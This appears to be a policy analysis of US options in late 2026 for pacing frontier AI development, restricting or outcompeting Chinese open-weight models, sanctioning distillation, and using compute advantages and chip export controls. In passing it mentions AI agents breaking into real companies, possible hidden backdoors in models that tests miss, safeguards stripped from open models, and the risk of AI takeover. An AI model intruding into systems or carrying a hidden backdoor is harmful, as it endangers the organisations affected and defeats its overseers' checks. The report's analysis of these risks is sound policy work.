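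This is nearly the opposite of the proposed split, because the government would examine models that their developers can still correct or withdraw and skip those that nobody can recall. As Forkast describes it, the framework would have covered the closed frontier model that Meta released in October but not Muse Spark Open, whose weights came out three days later. Exempting open-weight models that are well behind the frontier may be reasonable, but a capability threshold would do that while still covering stronger ones.

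Tech Policy Press argues that the industry's campaign against a ban on open models went too far. It thinks a ban would be a terrible idea, but that developers of open models should not be excused from reducing risks. It wants the government to include open-weight models in any programme for assessing risks.

### Slower release and slower development

All four designs, and all the restrictions Washington tried, control who can use a finished model, but none limits how fast a company can train the next one. A company that must wait 30 days before selling a model can use it during that time to write code and run experiments for its successor. It can also put the compute that customers would have used into research.

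Delay could therefore make China look closer without slowing the American companies at all. Suppose an American company finishes a model today, and a Chinese company will publish an equally good one in 90 days:

| American company's delay before release | Gap the public sees | Gap between finished American model and Chinese release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
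| 90 days | None | 90 days |

If an American company delayed a model's public release by 90 days, newspapers could report that China had caught up even though the company had already had the model for three months. That might increase political pressure to drop safety rules. Customers who compared only public models might also switch to the Chinese one, so the American company would lose sales without the world gaining any time to prepare for more powerful AI.

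The table assumes the Chinese company finishes on the same day in every case. But if it relies on distillation, it needs answers from the American model, which it cannot collect until that model is available. In the extreme case, a 30-day delay to the American model would also delay the Chinese model by 30 days. The public would still see a 90-day gap, while the real gap would grow to 120 days. How much a delay narrows the visible gap depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models, which outsiders cannot yet measure.

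Delaying a model's release can slow development indirectly, because the company earns nothing from a model it cannot sell and learns less about how people use it. But GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two weeks, which is unlikely to have changed OpenAI's research plans much. The June order against Anthropic may have disrupted research more, since it barred the company's foreign employees from using the two models. That was a side effect of using export controls, and there is no public evidence of how much work it delayed.

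Slowing release protects people against misuse, because it keeps a dangerous tool from attackers while defenders prepare. It does much less against the dangers that led Amodei to propose pacing. For example, a release rule would not have covered the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei made a related point in July, writing that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

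Anthropic's 14-day wait delays only the use of a new model in research, while the 30-day government review delays only its sale. A government that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would need a rule like Anthropic's, along with evaluators inside the company to check compliance.

### The case for an open frontier

The Open Source Initiative does not want open models to lag behind closed ones. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), it joined the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, in supporting calls for the United States to develop more open models. The two organisations argue that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs, and they want industry, universities and government to invest in them together.

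The June order illustrates why local control matters. Customers who had built their work around Fable 5 lost it in an afternoon because of a dispute they had no part in, but someone running an open-weight model on their own machines would not have been affected. Open weights also reduce costs because hosts compete on price, as the Manhattan Institute observes of Chinese models.

Neither benefit requires a frontier model. A company gets local control and low prices from a three-month-old model, and the open-weight model that helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in was several months behind the best closed ones. These arguments are therefore strong objections to a twelve-month wait, but weak ones to a threshold that holds back a few exceptionally dangerous models.

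The commentary in AI Frontiers objects more broadly that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". The risks look less speculative than they did when the commentary appeared in August 2025, since AI agents have now broken into real companies. But the concern about power has also become more serious. If the best models speed up the development of the next ones, as Amodei believes, the companies that control them may gain an advantage that outsiders with three-month-old models can never make up. Supporters of an open frontier can therefore use Amodei's premise to argue their case, although publishing the weights would also let many more people speed up development in the way he fears.

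American law could keep the frontier closed only while American companies were ahead. If a Chinese developer overtook them and published its weights, anyone could download a frontier model.

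## Proposals to restrict Chinese open models or compete with them

American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but the US government can make the model harder for American businesses and agencies to use, punish the company for how it built the model, or help American developers publish something better. US policymakers debated all of these options after Kimi K3 appeared, but had adopted few of them by late November 2026.

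### What officials considered and what they decided

Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models long before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies on it. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. The National Security Agency (NSA) and a White House cyber office considered publishing a warning about Chinese developers. The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four plans.

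Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and K3's success gave the plans new support. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) took these comments to mean that the administration wanted to preserve open AI development while being tough on China.

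The administration also wanted to avoid a new trade dispute. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Bessent's threat, Beijing warned that it would answer any penalties with its own.

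The August framework for reviewing new models did not restrict Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne on 20 November, said officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

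Under the main new rule, in force since 19 November, the United States requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could slow development of the next Chinese model but does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

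| Measure | Legal power | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Commerce Department's supply-chain powers | No ban |
| Liability for hosts | Executive order | No order |
| Compulsory disclosure | A new federal rule | Under discussion |
| Procurement limits | Government control over its own purchases | Alibaba and Baidu barred from Pentagon contracts; wider bills pending |
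| Official warnings | No new power needed | September warning addressed to AI developers |
| Sanctions for distillation | Entity List, emergency economic powers, a 2022 intellectual property law | No sanctions on these grounds |

### A ban on business use

A ban would mainly hurt American companies. AsiaOne reports that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. These companies would have to switch to a more expensive or worse model and retest their products.

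Large companies would probably obey a ban on Chinese open models, and the government could also enforce it through the cloud companies that own enough hardware to run a model like K3. A ban would be harder to enforce on smaller models, because anyone can run them privately. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

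In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on China, both led by Republicans, compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. A model is harder for inspectors to find than a radio on a tower, because a company can download it once, adapt and rename it, and sell it inside another product without saying where it came from.

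A ban would do even less to stop attackers. The committees cite break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have taken that model away from the attacker, but it could make American businesses less dependent on Chinese suppliers, the committees' other concern.

The liability order would have put the cost on hosting companies first. No host can guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters has no hidden flaw, so many would have stopped offering Chinese models. Customers with their own hardware could have kept running the models, but start-ups that rent hardware would have lost access.

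The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing, and did not know whether the idea was gaining support. A notice is easy to write, but it may drive customers away even when the risk is small. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its few Chinese models through American providers that keep its data separate. A useful notice would therefore include where a company processes data as well as who trained the model. Companies would also have to rely on their suppliers to be honest, because they may not know which models are in the software they buy.

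### Limits on government purchases

The government can restrict what its own agencies buy without any power over private companies, and it already limits some purchases. Since 30 June, the Pentagon has barred direct contracts with Alibaba and Baidu, which are on its list of Chinese military companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). But most people get Alibaba's Qwen models as free downloads, which require no contract with the company, so a rule about contracts may not cover them.

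In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes two proposals to restrict the US government's use of Chinese AI models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's draft defence bill would direct the Pentagon to ban models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models that others had substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

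American software companies that sell to the government would bear most of the cost. A small supplier might have to replace the model in its product for every customer, because maintaining a separate government version would cost too much. Suppliers would also need records of where their models came from. Compliance with the rule on distillation would be especially hard to check, for the same reasons that outsiders cannot tell how much of K3 came from American models.

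Even so, copying undermines this measure less than it would undermine a general ban, because an agency can remove Alibaba's Qwen from its own systems however many copies exist elsewhere. The government has some Chinese AI to remove. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

### Official warnings and the Ball–Manidis dispute

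An agency can also publish a warning that companies are free to ignore. But a bank that ignored it and later had a security breach would have to explain itself to its supervisors and insurers, so banks, hospitals and power companies might treat a warning almost as a ban. They and their customers would bear the cost of more expensive models, and the Chinese developer would lose business without a hearing.

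Dean Ball of OpenAI discussed how such warnings could deter regulated companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The entrepreneur Will Manidis read this as a proposal and called it regulatory capture. Ball says he was predicting what the government would do, not recommending it.

The prediction was plausible, since officials had considered such a warning in 2025. One person close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open models. That helps explain why Manidis was suspicious of someone who works for OpenAI, but it is not evidence of what Ball meant. An influential person's forecast can also make an outcome more likely, even if that person doesn't want it, because cautious companies may act before the government does.

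On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies told American developers to protect their work. Although the warning was addressed to developers, a bank's lawyers might still see the accusation as a reason to avoid the six companies.

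Warnings can work after weights have spread, because they change which models cautious organisations choose to run, but they have no effect on criminals. Their value also depends on whether the danger is real, which is difficult to establish. The House committees found that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests do not detect. If so, a company would struggle to confirm or refute a warning about a hidden backdoor.

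### Fedasiuk's plan to punish fraud

Ryan Fedasiuk, who predicted that China would close its most powerful models, has also proposed sanctions on developers that carry out large-scale distillation by using fake identities and purpose-built systems to get around a competitor's controls. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) opposes a ban on distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that trying to enforce one would protect two or three leading companies from everyone else.

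The government would first need a way to check the accusations. Most of the evidence now comes from the companies that say they are victims, which compete with the companies they accuse. Fedasiuk wants CAISI or another independent body to set criteria and verify attacks. Officials could then use the Entity List, emergency economic powers or limits on American cloud services against the developers responsible, and could also list the middlemen who help them. Fedasiuk would exempt developers that train on the open internet or distil openly released models.

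Congress has considered a similar law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests that the government also consider using an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

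Fedasiuk concedes that sanctions cannot take back a published model. They are meant to make the next extraction campaign slower, smaller and more expensive. Their effect would depend on the type of sanction. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, but it still produced GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face still used an earlier Z.ai model during the July break-in. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, so it does not stop them from downloading the company's free weights.

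Financial sanctions could hurt a developer more if it needs foreign revenue. The House committees report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If sanctions prohibited those agreements, large American hosts could not use the models lawfully. Sanctions would have much less effect on a model under the standard MIT licence, which lets companies use it without contacting the developer. They might therefore encourage Chinese developers to release their models under more permissive licences.

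### Objections to the plan

Fedasiuk's legal argument depends partly on trade secrets. He accepts that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, but argues that a developer can own the secret behaviour that only millions of answers would reveal. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, had rejected this approach a few weeks earlier. The owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. An American appeals court once allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a private database and alleged copying of software code.

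Sokhansanj made an exception for information that ordinary users cannot see, such as a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that distillers had obtained it. That may have changed in October, when, according to Zhou, Anthropic alleged that large numbers of requests were extracting its models' reasoning. If an independent body confirmed this, Fedasiuk's claim would be stronger by Sokhansanj's test.

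The two agree about fraudulent access. Breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but using false accounts to regain access after a company has cut it off might violate the law. Sokhansanj therefore recommends helping companies share information and build cases against such conduct. He thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as prevention, and wants CAISI to find out how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before the government takes stronger action.

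Anthropic's own figures support this caution. In February it attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total but still made some of China's strongest models. Fedasiuk himself expects that stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, supports sanctions but gives priority to enforcing chip controls and keeping Chinese developers out of American cloud services. These measures would limit Chinese developers' progress from every source, including honest research, rather than only punish fraud.

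David Sacks, the investor who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, has suggested that better technical defences could make government action less urgent. Anthropic says the measures it announced in October cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. Detection is not easy, because copying can be spread across many accounts. The February campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Defences also cost Anthropic revenue and can inconvenience honest users. But unlike sanctions, they can stop copying before it happens.

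Sanctions would also harm people who had nothing to do with distillation. American hosts and their customers could lose access to a model, and Beijing could retaliate against American exporters.

### The July letter and the case against restrictions

Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published their open letter on 24 July to discourage this kind of crackdown. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that open systems "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable and widely available". The companies also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

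Most signatories sell chips, computing or software, so they profit when open models spread. OpenAI's interests are less straightforward, because it mainly sells access to closed models and has accused Chinese developers of distillation. A signatory could support sanctions for fraud or limits on government purchases without contradicting the letter's general defence of openness.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the campaign and arranged to meet Senator Mark Warner, who had called for mandatory safety testing. The campaign later lost some political strength. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The episode has increased pressure in Washington for tougher measures,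 but it does not affect whether the letter's arguments were right.

Start-ups have the most direct complaint. Harry Godfrey, who heads their trade group, the Little Tech Association, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". He was talking about a ban on open models from all countries, so a ban on Chinese models alone would threaten fewer companies. It might still be very damaging, since the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

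Lambert and Xu argue more broadly from the history of open-source software. Students learn from it without paying large companies, hobbyists turn it into new products, and it helps small competitors challenge big ones. Linux, for example, gave companies an alternative to Windows and now runs most of the world's cloud computers. Lambert and Xu see open-weight models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, and want the government to respond to China's success by supporting open models at home.

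Their argument is stronger on competition than on security. They cite the saying that with enough people looking, all software bugs are easy to find. But that applies to source code, which programmers can read, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its trillions of numbers. Open weights let more people test a model and correct the faults they find, including censorship, but testers could still miss a backdoor that only appears in rare circumstances.

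### The American alternatives

American developers already publish open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, Amazon's Ergo, and Beam from the start-up Reflection AI. Beam, released in October, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, so it is relatively cheap to run. Ergo, the strongest of these models by Raschka's measure, still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

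The House committees nevertheless conclude that the United States lacks a competitive alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". A model that is only slightly weaker can still lose customers if it costs more to run, is harder to adapt or has a restrictive licence. Fedasiuk thinks developers choose Qwen and Kimi for these practical reasons.

Hedlin has the most ambitious plan to change this. The federal government would promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models met set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. This promise, called an advance market commitment, is meant to help developers raise private money, which is difficult when they intend to give the product away. Hedlin thinks the commitment would need to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

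He also wants the agencies that gain most from adapting a model and running it themselves to prefer secure American open-weight models. This would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. The preference would need a quality standard, or agencies could end up with worse tools than they have now.

Hedlin also proposes that the leading closed developers sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers, who could then legally train on the best models' answers. The sellers would be helping create cheaper competitors, so the price might have to be high. Chinese developers could also download the resulting models and learn from them, which even Fedasiuk would regard as fair competition.

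Fedasiuk prefers several smaller forms of support:

- a special allocation for open-weight models within the National AI Research Resource, a pool of shared computing power for researchers;
- a Pentagon commitment to buy hosting and support for American open-weight models;
- public funding for training data that anyone may use.

In return, developers would have to use permissive licences and document their training data. Under the Pentagon commitment, money would go to models that the department used, whereas Hedlin's payments could reward a model that scored well but had few users.

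### Whether the money is enough

A rough calculation shows what the proposed sums could buy. Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then cost

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million.

| Source of money | Amount | Equivalent number of such runs |
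|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year | 3 a year |
| Nvidia's investment in Reflection AI | About $800 million | 5 to 6 |
| Hedlin's commitment, if worth $20 billion | $20 billion | 144 |

Besides the final training run, developers pay for researchers, data, failed experiments and the chips to serve customers. The research resource would also have to support scientists across the country, so it could not spend its whole budget on one model. Fedasiuk points out that the $2.6 billion estimate doesn't include an open-weights programme. The resource would help universities study and adapt models, but would be unlikely to produce a competitor to Kimi by itself.

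Hedlin's $20 billion looks large enough. It would let the government pay two developers $500 million each every quarter for five years. Repeated payments would matter because Moonshot replaced K3 with a better open-weight model after 100 days. A single large prize might buy a model that was out of date by the following year. The performance standard would also have to rise, perhaps by requiring each winner to match the best Chinese open-weight model at the time.

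The same $20 billion would cover less than five months of OpenAI's recent operating losses. But a company that publishes its weights does not need to spend as much, because other companies run its models for many of its customers.

### Whether an American model would be safer

Customers who switched from Chinese models to a good American one would no longer have to worry about a backdoor planted in China or about Beijing cutting off future versions. They would still need to test the model, since an American developer can also make mistakes.

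Replacing Chinese open models with American ones would do nothing by itself to prevent misuse. The House committees say attackers can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. American open-weight models have the same weakness, and their developers cannot recall them either.

Hedlin responds that American developers are well placed to find safeguards that last and ways to remove dangerous abilities. They could share these methods with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The payments could encourage this work if a model had to pass tests after deliberate attempts to make it dangerous. Even if this succeeded, an attacker could still use a less protected Chinese model unless its developer adopted the same methods.

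The added danger therefore depends on how strong the American model is compared with what people can already download. A model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro could win customers from Moonshot while giving attackers little new. A model that matched Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, would win more customers, but it would also give attackers abilities that no open-weight model yet offers. Moonshot could also download it and use it to build its next model.

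## Whether the United States can slow down and keep its lead

The most common objection to pacing is that China would catch up while American companies held back. Amodei partly accepts this. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. The best public closed model is about three months ahead of the best open-weight one. If that is also the American lead over China, companies could slow down by only about three months.

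Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October, thinks the United States has much more room to slow down. On this view, having about nine times China's compute is a larger American advantage than a research lead of a few months, and China would need years to close the compute gap. Parrack assumes that safety is a good reason for pacing and defines pacing narrowly. Companies would do less frontier research than they could, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it, but would keep selling and using AI as before.

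### What nine times the compute would buy

A ninefold U.S. compute advantage over China is plausible but near the top of the range of estimates. Epoch AI puts the U.S. share of compute at 72% and China's at 10%, a ratio of about 7. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77% and 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang gives a ratio of roughly 7 in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives 10.

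More compute speeds up research, though not in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If speed grows as some power *k* of compute, then

3.5ᵏ = 1.9, so k = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Part of the reason is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The same rule means that a company can give up a lot of compute without losing much speed:

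| American company's research compute, relative to its Chinese rival's | Share of its full research budget | Speed relative to the rival | Speed relative to its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times | 76% |
| Equal | 29% | Equal | 53% |

Parrack suggests the middle option, in which the American company uses twice as much compute for research as its rival, extends its lead, and puts its remaining compute into safety and security. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants a large slowdown, because the company would still move at three-quarters of its full speed. To halve its speed, it would have to cut its research compute by about three-quarters.

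*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cut of about that size. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. By the square-root rule, this would reduce its speed to 54% of the maximum. A Chinese rival with 3.5 times less compute that kept using 64% for capabilities research would move at almost the same speed.

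Larsen and Dean estimate that a slightly stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, by a year. Under that cap, the American company would move at about 91% of its rival's speed and lose roughly a month of its lead each year. The United States could keep its lead for a while at that rate. But Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

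Parrack also argues that pacing might not make companies any slower, because accidents delay them too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But OpenAI is only one company, and better testing might have prevented some of those setbacks without a general slowdown.

### How much compute would be left for everything else

Parrack's other argument, which does not depend on research speed, is that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running models.

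The factor of 17 compares the compute each country has left after research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses 0.5 units for research and an American company matches that amount, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. The American remainder is only 8.5 times China's total compute.

The United States has several frontier companies, however, and each might want to match the Chinese total. If *n* companies did so, the advantage would be

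(9 − 0.5n) ÷ 0.5 = 18 − n.

Each additional company lowers the figure by one. The estimate of total compute matters more:

| American compute relative to China's | One company matches China | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 times | 11.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 7 times | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 times | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 times | 19 | 17 | 15 |

The conclusion holds under all of these changes, since even the lowest figure leaves the United States with almost eight times as much compute for everyday use as China. But having more compute does not guarantee using it well. A JPMorganChase report describes American strategy as concentrated on the frontier and Chinese strategy as increasingly centred on deployment. Much of America's compute also belongs to companies that use it to serve customers around the world, so the government could not simply redirect it to run AI workers.

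Parrack adds that the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. The extra defenders would help with work that can be divided among many copies of a model, such as searching software for flaws. They would help less when the attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, or when the owner of a vulnerable system is slow to install the fix.

### Where the calculation could fail

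Parrack's claim that each American frontier company could match China's research with a small fraction of its compute is harder to defend. For half of China's compute to be only a fifth of an American company's, the company would need 2.5 times as much compute as all of China. Since it has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, that counterpart would have to own about 71% of all the AI compute in China.

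If the counterpart owned a quarter instead, the American company would have 0.875 units and would need 57% of them to match China. The counterpart's share would grow if Beijing made its companies pool their compute while American ones kept competing, an objection Parrack considers. An American company that spent 64% of its compute on research would about match the pooled Chinese project. If its research were capped at 15%, it would move at half the project's speed. The United States would be far ahead again if it pooled its compute too, but its companies would first have to overcome their rivalry and their worries about antitrust law.

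Smuggled and domestic chips could also reduce the advantage. If they doubled China's compute, the American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the company could slow only to 76% of its full speed before its rival began to gain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why China would struggle to double its compute with its own chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each batch than Taiwan's TSMC does, and its chips perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. The AI Futures Project expects that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028 and that China will still need some smuggled chips.

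Better algorithms make compute less decisive. The training figures Kaplan disclosed suggest that the final training run of a leading model doesn't require a huge stock of chips. The American advantage lies more in how many experiments companies can run beforehand. If both countries learn a new method, the ratio of their effective research compute stays the same. But if a Chinese company alone found a way to make its research compute 3.5 times as effective, the American company's advantage would disappear.

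The strongest evidence against a simple link between compute and speed is that the release lag has held steady or shrunk on most measures. It would grow by almost six months every year if American companies moved 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. By the square-root rule, Anthropic should have been more than three times as fast as both companies together, yet Z.ai's models remained only a few months behind.

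Chinese companies must therefore be making up ground in ways the formula leaves out. Following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. Followers can also read published research, hire experienced people and distil the leader's models. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress, pacing would slow both countries. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues make this argument in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), noting that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

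But Chinese companies may instead be better at research than their compute suggests. In that case, the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down than Parrack expects. Either explanation could account for the size of the gap, but a long American slowdown would show which is right.

Theft could quickly close the gap. Parrack concedes that the American research lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models, and cites earlier RAND research for the claim that companies are not on course to protect themselves from a determined state. A thief would still lack the chips to run the model on, so the United States could run many more copies. Parrack thinks pacing would give companies time to improve their security. Anthropic gave improving security as one of the main reasons for delaying its next model by six weeks.

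### What chip export controls do

Parrack's and Amodei's arguments both rely on keeping China short of compute. The US government requires companies to get a licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to China. It can do this because the chips are physical goods that only a few companies know how to make. The controls limit how fast China's stock of chips grows but don't remove those already there.

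American export controls on chips have never completely stopped Chinese progress. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American rules. Other Chinese companies have trained models on better chips in data centres outside China.

The rule on overseas data centres that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November is meant to stop this. It covers companies based in any country under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must also apply for licences, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up in China. The rule exempts systems used by online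 retailers and social media companies. It also formally repeals a worldwide licensing rule from the Biden administration that the department had already stopped enforcing.

The rule will hurt Chinese developers that train models in Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). How much it hurts them will depend on what officials count as "significant volumes" of computing and how closely they check who is renting it, since a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which agencies can put into force before they finish taking comments, so its details may change.

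Enforcement has been a problem for years. In 2024, American officials investigating the diversion of chips to China began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Two years later, House Democrats were still seeking records on whether officials had mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The administration is also divided. Reuters reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, though the Commerce Department normally handles export controls.

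Amodei pairs pacing with export controls because he thinks the United States can risk slowing down only while it is ahead. In his November essay, he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Export controls would slow China without its consent, and American companies could then slow down by a similar amount. Anthropic has also argued that the United States is most likely to succeed in safety talks with China if it has already defended its compute advantage. This may be true if Beijing wants a deal because it fears falling further behind, but Beijing could instead build its own chips and wait.

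### Why China sees containment

Amodei's plan looks much less like a safety measure from Beijing. He would restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, computing power and American models, use the wider lead to give American companies room to slow down, and then ask China to slow down as well. An expert quoted by the state newspaper Global Times warned that he risked turning a problem that needs cooperation into a zero-sum contest.

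Even a Chinese official who shared Amodei's fear of runaway AI would have a reason to reject an agreement that kept China in second place. American officials would probably refuse the same terms if China were ahead.

Chinese commentators also doubt that the controls will work. Asia Times reports a consensus among them that more restrictions will push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency could take a long time, as the AI Futures Project's account of SMIC suggests, and until then the controls would do what Amodei wants. But they would give China less reason to cooperate, and any American offer to relax them would lose value as Chinese chips improved.

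A trade might be possible before then. The United States could offer China more chips in return for verifiable limits on its frontier research. The risk is that the United States could not get the chips back if China later broke the agreement. Smaller deliveries, each conditional on an inspection, would reduce that risk. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

### What a lead is worth

How much risk to accept depends on what a lead in AI makes possible. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to the one nuclear weapons gave. Amodei also fears that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies.

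Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on teaching and AI, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country whose model solves the hardest mathematical problem might still have fewer robots than its rival or use AI in fewer factories. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Bauschard's example is a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or recover from. Even with such a system, an army would need minerals, factories, energy and trained people to build drones that use it.

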